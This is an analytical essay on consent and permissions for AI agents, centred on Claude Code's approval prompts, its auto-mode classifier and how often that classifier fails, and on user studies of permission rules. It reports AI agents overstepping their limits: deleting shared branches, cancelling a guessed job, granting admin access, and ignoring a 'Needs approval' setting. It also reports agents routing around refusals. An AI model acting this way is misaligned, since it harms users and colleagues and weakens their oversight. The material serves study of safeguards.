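Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers. A programmer types a request such as "fix the login page", and Claude reads the project's files, edits them and runs shell commands, which can do almost anything she could do on her own computer. In a single session, Claude may act on her express consent, on standing consent she gave weeks ago, or on a guess about what her request covers. Anthropic has published figures on how people respond to the tool's approval requests, and they give good reason to doubt that asking before every action protects anyone.

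### Prompts and saved rules

In Manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of running a project's tests with the command "npm test". The prompt shows the command and a short description above four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that start this way; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no.

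Answering yes to a permission prompt is express consent to one action. Choosing "don't ask again" also saves an allow rule, which gives standing consent to later commands of the same kind. For shell commands, the rule stays in force across sessions in the same project until the programmer removes it, but permission to edit files without asking ends with the session. Claude Code offers this option only if the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, so the programmer can at least see what she is agreeing to.

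She can also write rules herself. An ask rule makes Claude Code prompt her every time, and a deny rule forbids the action. Deny rules take priority over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules, even if the allow rule is more specific. She can view or remove any of her rules while Claude is working, and the change applies from Claude's next action. The householder needed the same kind of quick cancellation for her grocery order.

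A saved rule doesn't include a purpose or an end date, so those two fields of the consent record are still blank. The command "npm test" runs whatever the project currently defines as its tests. If the programmer saves the rule in March and a colleague adds a test in June that empties a shared database, the rule also allows that test to run.

Some rules are also far broader than others. In Git, a program that records the versions of a project, a rule for "git log" lets Claude view the project's history, while a rule for "git" covers every git command, including those that delete work. A rule for Python lets Claude run any Python program, although the programmer who saved the rule may have been thinking of a short script.

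### What users do with the prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many.

The 97% figure doesn't show this by itself, because a user who read every prompt would also approve 97 commands in 100 if that many were what they wanted. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting a plan often just means telling Claude what to change. Still, the 39% figure shows that people will push back when asked about the direction of the work.

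What people do to avoid the prompts is clearer evidence that the prompts annoy them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. These are very different choices. Clicking "don't ask again" is sensible for a test command that would otherwise need approval twenty times a day, but a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips prompts.

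In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules, such as one for Python, that have almost the same effect. Its wording doesn't make clear which users these percentages cover. If they cover all active users, about 48% of active users have given standing consent to nearly everything. If they cover only those who had written a rule, the share is about 24%.

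How much weight a reflexive approval should carry is debatable. By Bolinger's tests, it is consent unless the recipient has good evidence to the contrary. Anthropic has evidence that many users approve requests without reading them, but not that a particular user did so on a particular occasion. A programmer who approves a database deletion without reading the request is partly to blame for the loss, and so are the designers of a tool that first asked her fifty trivial questions.

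### How auto mode decides what the user authorized

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that reviews Claude's actions before they happen. Anthropic's documentation sets out the order of decisions, with some exceptions at each step:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules.
2. It approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the folder where Claude is working.
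3. It sends everything else to the classifier.

In auto mode, narrow allow rules, such as the one for "npm test", stay in force. Claude Code suspends rules that would let Claude run arbitrary programs, including rules for all shell commands or for Python, and restores them when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many users save such rules for convenience, and that keeping them active would let the most damaging commands bypass the classifier.

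This overrides the user's express consent. The override is easy to defend if she chose auto mode, because she asked for a check on Claude's actions that her old rule would let Claude skip. It also only reduces what Claude may do without review, and someone who wants no review can still choose the mode that skips it. The defence is weaker for a user who never chose auto mode and found it switched on.

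For actions that reach the classifier, Anthropic's basic principle is that the user's messages establish what she has authorized, and anything Claude chose for itself is unauthorized until she says otherwise. The classifier should treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. A general request doesn't authorize a particular destructive step. Anthropic's documentation gives the example that asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites the history of a project's shared copy, but "force-push this branch" does.

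The user can approve a blocked action in conversation, but Anthropic expects her to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough because it doesn't identify the branch. Her approval covers one action unless she makes clear that it is a standing approval. A few blocks remain even if she approves the action. For example, to send secrets outside her organization, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

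A refusal needs much less detail than a permission. If she says "don't push", the classifier should block pushes it would otherwise allow, until she lifts the ban. If she tells Claude to wait for her review before deploying, Claude cannot decide for itself that she has finished reviewing. The lower standard makes sense because misreading a refusal usually wastes some time, while misreading a permission can destroy work. But a refusal made in conversation can be lost, because Claude Code does not save it as a rule and may remove the message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

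The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations of them. Anthropic removes these so that Claude can't persuade the classifier, for instance by claiming that the user "implicitly approved it earlier". When Anthropic included Claude's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier became worse at judging actions that went too far. When Anthropic provided only Claude's proposed actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A force-push looks the same whether or not someone requested it, so a classifier without the user's messages has to either always block it or always allow it.

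When the classifier blocks an action, Claude is supposed to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This suits someone who wants to leave Claude running overnight, but it means Claude makes more choices about details that the user has not authorized.

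### "Clean up old branches" and "cancel my job"

Anthropic gives several examples adapted from its internal incident log. Two show how a request can permit less than it seems to.

Programmers keep branches, which are separate lines of work within a project, on their own computers and on a server shared with colleagues. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Claude listed the branches on the server, made up a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

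Suppose she has 12 branches on her laptop and the server holds 80, including 50 that her colleagues created. "Old" could mean that nobody has touched a branch for three months, or that the project's main version already includes its changes. Claude chose a definition and chose between the laptop and the server, and she had agreed to neither choice. Her instruction also authorizes Claude to act for her, but it does not supply her colleagues' consent for the branches they created.

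Claude can still list the branches for her, with each one's author and the date of its last change, because listing them changes nothing. If she replies "delete these four from the server" and names them, she has given permission for those four, and she can leave out any that belong to someone else.

In the other incident, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a long computation on a cluster, a group of computers that many people share. Claude listed the running jobs, picked the one whose name seemed closest, and tried to delete it. This user had stated the action clearly but had not said which job to cancel.

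The cluster might be running "lamp-images-2", which is hers, and "lamp-images-3", which a colleague started three days ago. If Claude picks the wrong one, the colleague loses three days of computing. The word "my" limited her request to jobs she owned, and a similar name is poor evidence of ownership.

Auto mode would block the deletion even if Claude had guessed correctly, and the user would then have to send one more message naming the job. The classifier doesn't receive the cluster's reply, so it cannot distinguish a job name Claude found there from one it invented. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hiding command results also protects the classifier from hostile text. By default, auto mode lets Claude delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session, since the earlier commands show where those jobs came from.

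### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic reported how the classifier had performed on real actions from inside the company. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about 40. It also let through 17%, or about 9, of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic had collected those 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

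The classifier first runs a quick check that flags anything suspicious, then a slower check that reconsiders only the flagged actions. The first check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the second check cut the wrong blocks from about 850 to about 40, but more than doubled the share of overreaching actions that got through.

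With only 52 actions, the 17% is very uncertain. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true miss rates that fit the result reasonably well. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of actions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The classifier missed 9 of 52 overreaching actions, which gives an interval of about 9% to 30% for its miss rate. The rate of wrong blocks is much more certain, with an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 actions.

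The interval covers only sampling error, not any bias from how Anthropic found the actions in the test. The set could include only actions that somebody noticed, and the classifier might do better or worse on unnoticed ones.

A user also needs to know how often Claude overreaches. Suppose it does so in 10 of every 10,000 actions. The classifier would then stop about 8 of the 10 and let 2 through, but it would also block about 40 harmless actions, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes. A user who noticed this might start approving blocked actions without reading them, which would bring back approval fatigue.

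Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

### Earlier approvals mistaken for consent

Anthropic examined overreaching actions that the classifier had missed. In most of them, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push, but had wrongly treated something the user said as permission for the action. For example, the user might have asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project) without mentioning a force-push, or might have approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic calls such material "approval-shaped evidence", and the classifier did not check whether it amounted to consent for everything the action would affect.

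These are mistakes about scope. Suppose that yesterday a programmer let Claude force-push a branch that only she uses, and today Claude wants to force-push one that three colleagues are working on. The two commands may differ by a single word, but yesterday's push put only her own work at risk. Her approval is some evidence that she doesn't mind force-pushes in general, but it doesn't give Claude permission for one that puts her colleagues' work at risk.

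A mismatch between a request and an action is easier to spot when the request is clear. In another incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic says that auto mode caught this. The classifier could compare the action with the level of access the user had stated, whereas a request to "clean up" doesn't provide such a definite standard.

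The classifier's misses also complicate the idea of manufactured authorization. An agent that force-pushes to finish tidying a pull request is a clear example of it, but the classifier accepted the same weak evidence with no task to finish. Using a separate model to decide removes the motive, but it is still hard to work out how much someone's words permit. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no change that did more good than harm.

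The diagnosis may rest on very few cases. If Anthropic examined only the nine or so misses in this test, "most" could mean five. The company's later figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the classifier now makes this mistake less often. Outside researchers have begun to study the problem. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight other guardrail set-ups respected the permission given, and only two made no errors on 160 inputs.

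### How people compare with the classifier

How auto mode compares with manual review depends heavily on how carefully the person reviews. To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a specially built test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

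The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed only 6 that a tester refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

In this study, requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode's classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped on its own.

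The testers also did worse as they saw more prompts. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue that Anthropic has published. It would be stronger if Anthropic had said how it chose when to show each dangerous prompt. If the timing was not random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

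The artificial task probably made the testers less careful, because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A programmer is likely to look harder at a command that would delete her own database. On the other hand, knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful. Even if real users refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop about 41%, less than half the share that auto mode stopped.

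A more important limit is that the commands were clearly dangerous, so the study tested whether a reviewer notices danger, which the classifier already did well in March. It provides little evidence of how a reviewer would handle a force-push that might or might not fall under "clean up the PR", so the 89% doesn't show that auto mode has become better at judging consent.

The study also used inattentive review as its baseline. Anthropic reports no comparison with a design that prompts a person only about the few actions most likely to do harm. People rejected plans at a high rate, so they might read such prompts if they were rare, but this needs its own test.

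Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. The model rated how severe any harm was, from 0 (easily reversed) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company), and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for.

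These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode is safer overall. Suppose, hypothetically, that the safety system flags 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm would then number 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate despite its lower share. Anthropic does not give the numbers needed to rule this out. Users may also choose different modes for different kinds of work, and someone about to change a live system may prefer to approve each step.

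All these figures come from Anthropic, which makes the tool and published them to explain a change to it. The evidence that people approve dangerous commands without noticing is still hard to dismiss, because the gap in the testers' study is so large. The evidence that auto mode prevents more harm in ordinary use is considerably weaker.

### Automated approval as an opt-out default

At first, users had to choose auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview and warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that it was available only on Team plans, and that an administrator had to approve it first.

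Five months later, auto mode became an opt-out default. From 14 August, Anthropic started new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set another mode. By late November, the current version of Claude Code did the same on every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor, except for some organizations with special privacy requirements for health data.

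Users can leave auto mode with a keystroke or change a setting to opt out of it for all future sessions, and administrators can turn it off for everyone. People who had already chosen another mode keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. Everyone else gets a notice the first time, which in a terminal appears once at the top of the session.

Under Simmons's conditions, a user who reads the notice and carries on has arguably given tacit consent, because she knows what has changed and can object at any time without penalty. A user who used to answer prompts all day will probably notice that they have stopped, even if she missed the message. A new user has no such clue, so leaving the setting unchanged is weak evidence of what she wants. Widespread use of auto mode won't show that users prefer it either, since people often keep a default because they think it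 is recommended.

This default differs from a pre-ticked marketing box because it governs how Claude Code interprets everything the user says afterwards. When a newcomer types "clean up old branches", a classifier she may not know about determines how far her permission extends. Anthropic can still defend the default as safer for the average user than prompts she has stopped reading, but that defence rests on its test results rather than her consent, much like Meta's reliance on legitimate interests.

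A defence based on averages is weakest for careful reviewers, who lose more protection than they gain. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers use. Because auto mode is the default for these users too, they have to know about the recommendation and act on it.

A programmer who maintains a shop's payment system could leave auto mode on for routine work and add an ask rule for the command that puts changes live. Claude Code would then prompt her before running that command, even in auto mode. She would be more likely to read the prompt if it appeared twice a week instead of a hundred times a day.

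## Studies of permissions that users write in advance or software predicts

Most people who use an agent for email, travel or shopping are not programmers, but they would tire of constant questions too. Researchers have tested two ways of asking them less. A user can write rules in advance, which gives the agent standing consent for whatever the rules allow. Alternatively, software can predict her answer from her earlier decisions and those of similar people. This is a statistical form of presumed consent, because nobody has asked her.

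### Learning from past answers

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant using scenarios from eight areas of life, including health, travel, finance and entertainment. In each scenario, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a particular tool, such as passport details with a travel-booking service. They had four options: always share, share but ask me next time, don't share but ask me next time, and never share. In a quarter of the scenarios, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need, and the researchers warned participants that this could happen.

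The researchers then built a predictor with two parts. The first makes suggestions based on participants who made similar decisions to the user's, much as a film website recommends films that similar viewers liked. The second is a language model that predicts whether the user would allow a new request. Its input includes a short description of her, covering her age group, use of AI and attitude to privacy, as well as her past decisions and the first part's most confident suggestions. The researchers tested the predictor on scenarios they had held back.

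Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time. When it answered only if highly confident, it was right 94.4% of the time but answered only 25.9% of requests.

For people with no past decisions on record, accuracy fell to 66.9%. Approving every request would have been more accurate, since participants had allowed 69.3% of the requests in the test. With decisions from just one to four tasks, accuracy rose to 77.7%.

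### Forty-seven wrong grants in 1,000 requests

Overall accuracy gives wrong refusals and wrong grants equal weight, although a user may be unable to get back data shared through a wrong grant.

The test set contained 7,563 decisions, of which 2,319 were refusals. The predictor wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. In 1,000 requests with the same mix, the number of wrong grants would be:

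1,000 × (2,319 / 7,563) × 0.152 ≈ 47

An agent that made 20 such requests a day would therefore share something against its user's wishes about once a day. The same calculation for the other conditions gives these results:

| For every 1,000 requests | Wrong grants | Wrong refusals | Questions left for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 307 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor, no past decisions | 94 | 238 | 0 |
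| Predictor, decisions from 1 to 4 tasks | 78 | 145 | 0 |
| Predictor, full history | 47 | 103 | 0 |
| Full history, confident predictions only | About 15 mistakes of both kinds together | | 741 |

The mistakes would fall unevenly. With a full history, the predictor made no wrong grants for 37% of users. But for one user, who shared data freely in some areas of life and refused in others, it was right only 49% of the time. It also did badly on payment details, mostly by refusing requests that people had allowed.

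The test left out every answer of "ask me next time". When the assistant requested data that a task needed, participants chose "always" only 34% of the time on average and "never" 11%, so more than half of their answers were "ask me next time". Leaving these out makes sense if the aim is to learn lasting preferences, but a predictor in daily use would still face the same requests. Someone who says "ask me next time" has said that she wants to make the next decision herself, so acting on even a correct prediction of it would go against her instruction. She is also usually there to be asked, unlike an unconscious patient whose wishes a model might estimate.

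A predictor can also learn people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model trained on those answers could score well by sharing the same unnecessary data. Its accuracy measures how well it matches what people clicked, which may differ from what they would have chosen if they had understood the request.

Wu and colleagues call their system a proof of concept and expect a finished product to send uncertain cases to the user, which would be about three in four requests at their strictest setting.

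### Rules for one simulated day

In principle, written rules avoid the guesswork. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested them in August with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Participants supervised a scripted assistant through 18 actions on a day of travel. Eleven were necessary for the user's request, and the other seven went beyond it, which Yan calls overreach. In those seven, the assistant tried to telephone the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, read the user's bank transactions, read her private messages, and post publicly that she was going away.

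Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, 44 people decided only on the ten actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven overreaching ones. The model let the other eight through. In the third, 35 people wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they could have the assistant act automatically, ask first or never act.

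The people who wrote rules stopped 40% of overreaching actions, compared with 60% for those who decided every action and 54% for those helped by the model. After statistical adjustment, the gap between the rule-writers and those who decided every action was 20 percentage points, with a plausible range from 8 to 32. The gap between the rule-writers and those helped by the model was less certain.

Most of the rules settled nothing in advance:

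| Rule | Times chosen | Overreaching actions covered | Went ahead | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do it automatically | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask me first | 114 | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 140 | 245 | 148 | 97 |

"Never" rules worked, but they also blocked 11 necessary actions. They would not have had this drawback for private information, because neither of the two actions in that category was necessary. Yet 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask" there. They could not know what would come up that day, so it was reasonable to keep the decision open.

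The rules did not reliably stop actions that the rule-writers had said they wanted stopped. Before the day began, all participants said how an assistant should handle examples of such actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer who had said "never" to an example was later asked about the matching action under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Seventeen of the 35 rule-writers did this at least once. Participants still reported feeling in control under all three arrangements.

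Users approved 133 of the 148 actions when asked, and their own rules allowed the other 15, so it would be wrong to count the 148 as actions taken without permission. On Bolinger's account, a clear approval is normally consent, even from someone who gave a different answer ten minutes earlier. All 31 rule-writers whom the assistant asked about calling the airport said yes, and many may have welcomed the help. It is harder to say that of the 17 out of 23 who let it read the private messages.

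It is unclear why the rule-writers approved so much. The strictest people may have chosen "never", so that only the more permissive ones saw prompts. This can explain only part of the gap, because even with the automatic blocks included, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who decided everything. Writing rules may also have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but the study could not test this. Late in recruitment, Yan added people only to the rules group, which weakens the random assignment, but the gap was similar, at 25 points, among the 94 participants recruited before then.

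Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person. They didn't clearly save time, since participants first had to write them, though that writing time would matter less over weeks of use.

A real product would also have to work out which actions each rule covers. Yan sorted the 18 actions by hand, but separately tested whether a language model could sort 120 real software tools by their names and descriptions. A simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. If a user forbids all deletion, a tool with a misleading description might still delete her files.

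### What commercial agents let users decide

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June. Twelve of the proposals try to spare users the work of specifying permissions, either by accepting rules in plain language or by predicting the permissions. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

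The commercial agents generally made it easier to change permissions, but most relied on asking users frequently. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, let users switch on automated review, but only for all tools in a session at once.

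Anthropic's Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". The researchers selected "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, then asked Claude to draft and send an email. It created the draft without showing an approval prompt, and when they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

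She had chosen a setting that told Claude to ask before creating drafts. A specific instruction about how to get her permission should override an inference from her request, even though a person who asks for a draft presumably wants one and an unsent draft does little harm. If it doesn't, she cannot know which of her settings the software will follow. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn the behaviour off without removing Claude's access to the tool.

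Once a user had let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, she could not revoke that permission within the app. A new session started without it, but an old session still had it if she reopened the conversation. These details may already be out of date.

### Whether an approval shows a preference

People who use agents at work consider the context of a request as well as the type of action. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost all of the 107 were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other kinds of request. Around four in five were more willing if the access had clear limits or the agent worked in an isolated environment, and two-thirds were less willing if a request didn't fit the task. Sixty-two percent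 would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a computer.

Permission to use a workspace or tool doesn't settle what the agent may do with it. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. For example, an agent told "don't open my password file" could still look for the password elsewhere, unless the user also ruled out anything that needs the password.

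Wu and colleagues found people's choices consistent enough to predict, especially within one area of life, but Yan found that people often approved what they had earlier said they would never allow. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because a third of the practitioners in their study said they had become less careful over time and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

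These findings are partly compatible. Someone can be predictable because she has stable views, or because she has stopped reading and always clicks yes. A predictor trained on her clicks would be accurate in both cases, but it would be predicting what she wants only in the first. An experiment could distinguish these cases by showing people a few of their past approvals again, without time pressure, and testing the predictor against their reconsidered answers.

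The simulated tasks leave out most of what would make people change their minds. Nobody in Yan's study lost $25 or had a stranger learn that their house was empty, and the session took about 11 minutes. Someone who had come home to a burgled house might change her rule on publishing to "never", while someone who had seen six months of harmless prompts might approve things she would have refused on the first day. Wu's participants gave permission to share imaginary records, and imaginary bank details are easy to share. The practitioners described real work, but from memory and in their own favour: 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, while only 48% said they read the requests carefully.

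Still, many people in both simulations did not want to settle these questions in advance, though neither study was designed to show this. In Yan's study, participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and in the prediction study, more than half of the answers about necessary data left the next decision open. The fixed options may be partly responsible, since a single rule for all spending has to cover both a taxi that the user ordered and a lounge pass that she didn't. Narrower rules might be easier to commit to.

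Prediction could help people write such rules. Yan suggests that software notice when a user keeps approving messages to the same person, and propose a rule for that recipient alone. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that drafts a formal permission from a plain-language request, such as one for access to July's calendar, and lets the user edit it before it takes effect. The software's guess is a proposal, which becomes standing consent when the user accepts it. She might accept it without reading it, but she would face one question about a lasting rule instead of dozens about single actions.

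### Adding limits, an end date and a way to cancel

A standing permission is easier to trust if the service that receives the agent's request can check the permission's terms. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a digital credential that would let a shop or other service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed the agent to do.

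The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0, a common standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. Without changes, OAuth suits agents poorly. As *AI Identity* (2026) explains, an agent may reuse the user's own access token and so impersonate her, or hold a credential that gives it far more access than the task requires.

Suppose the householder used a delegation credential for her weekly groceries:

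1. She approves a credential that names her, her agent and the shop.
2. It allows one grocery order a week, costing no more than 90 euros, until 31 March.
3. A digital signature lets the shop detect any change to these terms.
4. Each Thursday the agent presents the credential, and the shop checks the signature, the price, the date and whether she has cancelled.
5. After she cancels, or once 31 March has passed, the shop refuses further orders.

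Her original instruction left the end date open, as Claude Code's saved allow rules do. The credential also lets the shop enforce the spending limit. If the limit were only in the agent's instructions, a misunderstanding or a malicious web page could lead the agent to overspend. With the credential, the shop would reject an order for 140 euros in either case. South and colleagues make the same point about an agent that books flights. They also suggest separate credentials for separate parts of life, so that a service could stop an agent from using work documents to fill in a personal form.

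An expiry date limits the damage from a forgotten permission or a slow cancellation. If the shop checked only the signature and the date, it would keep accepting the credential after the householder cancelled it, until it expired. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used sign-in standard, therefore recommends time limits and treats reliable revocation as essential. Another design keeps the real credential in a secure vault and gives the agent only a reference to it. Cancelling the reference then ends the agent's access, because the agent never held the credential and could not have copied it.

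The proposed standard also forbids an agent from passing on more permission than it holds. According to *AI Identity*, this is hard to enforce because no widely used type of token carries a verifiable record of the whole chain of delegation.

None of this ensures that the terms match what the user meant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptography can stop a permission from growing as agents pass it on, but its original scope may still depend on a model. If the software turned "get the usual groceries" into permission to buy anything in the shop, the signature would protect that broader permission. The shop also can't check the purpose of an order, so it would still deliver to an empty house while the householder was abroad. The credential proves only that she gave permission, so the shop must still decide whether to admit the agent.

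Cancelling a permission may not end all the access it gave, because another permission may cover some of the same data. Suppose the householder lets her agent read her calendar for October, and later lets it read the whole year. If she then cancels the year-long permission, the agent can still read October. *AC4A* leaves users to manage such overlaps. A better cancel button would show her what the agent could still open after she pressed it.

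## What the cases have in common, and when a wrong inference costs more than a question

A digital credential can enforce a spending limit, but someone still has to decide what the householder meant to allow. All eight cases involve a decision of this kind, based on evidence weaker than explicit consent. The table compares them, with emergency treatment and organ donation in separate rows.

| Case | Evidence of consent | Did the person know? | Chance to refuse in time | Can anyone undo the act? | Who benefits | Who checks the inference |
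|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery under the boundaries proposal | None, until someone works out the boundary protocols | Yes | Until the anaesthetic takes effect | No | The patient | The protecting AI, which has no rule about consent yet |
| Parcel on the doorstep | Her order, together with custom | Yes | Easy | Yes | Householder, shop and courier | Nobody, unless she complains |
| Emergency treatment | None, only a guess at his wishes | No | None, unless he left a refusal | Often not | The patient | The doctor, and sometimes a court later |
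| Organ donation by deemed consent | Silence during life | Often not | Easy, but only before death | No | Other patients | The family |
| AI training on public posts | None claimed | Only if she saw the notice | About six weeks | Only to a limited extent | Meta and users of its AI | A court, in a quick review |
| Shopping agent on Amazon | The customer's request, against the shop's refusal | Yes | Amazon refused, but the agent was hard to detect | Usually, for an order | Customer and Perplexity | Courts, afterwards |
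| "Sort out my inbox" | A vague instruction | She knew the task, but not each step | Easy if the agent asks first | Archiving yes, sent replies no | The user | The agent itself |
| Claude Code in auto mode | The user's messages and saved rules | She knew the request, but often not the command | Seconds, if she is watching | Most edits yes, some deletions no | The user | A separate classifier |
| Predicted permissions | Past answers, hers and other people's | Not unless someone tells her | None before the data leaves | Rarely | The user and the agent's maker | Nobody, unless the software refers doubtful cases to her |

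The parcel is the easiest case because the householder knows about the delivery and can object afterwards without losing anything. Organ donation and AI training also offer a simple way to refuse, but people have to learn about the default and refuse before the act becomes permanent.

Agents also overstep when they are working for the person whose permission is in doubt, not just when they profit at that person's expense, as the sellers of unordered goods did. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of overreach and ran them on four models in 24 set-ups. The agents went beyond their instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, although every task could be completed within them. The set-ups that completed more tasks were no better or worse at staying within their instructions.

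### When a question is worth asking

An agent that is unsure of its permission can act at once or ask first. Let p be the chance that the person would refuse, L the loss if the agent acts against her wishes, c the cost of a question, and r the share of unwanted actions that a question actually stops. Acting at once has an expected loss of p × L. Asking costs c, and the unwanted actions that she approves by mistake still cost (1 − r) × p × L. Asking is therefore better when

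c + (1 − r) × p × L < p × L

which simplifies to

r × p × L > c

Researchers have long compared acting and asking in this way. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites a 1999 argument for this comparison by Eric Horvitz. In the paper's own model, people always answer correctly, which is equivalent to r = 1.

Suppose a coding agent is 95% sure that a programmer wants a change, so p is 0.05, and a question takes her half a minute. If the change is an edit, she needs two minutes to reverse it. If it is a permanent deletion, she needs ten hours to rebuild her work. An attentive reviewer might stop 90% of unwanted actions, while the testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. These are the results in minutes:

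| | Expected loss without asking | Loss prevented if r = 0.9 | Loss prevented if r = 0.136 | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible edit | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.014 | 0.5 |
| Irreversible deletion | 30 | 27 | 4.1 | 0.5 |

With either reviewer, asking about the edit wastes time and asking about the deletion is worthwhile. But with the inattentive reviewer, about 26 of the 30 minutes of expected loss remain after the question.

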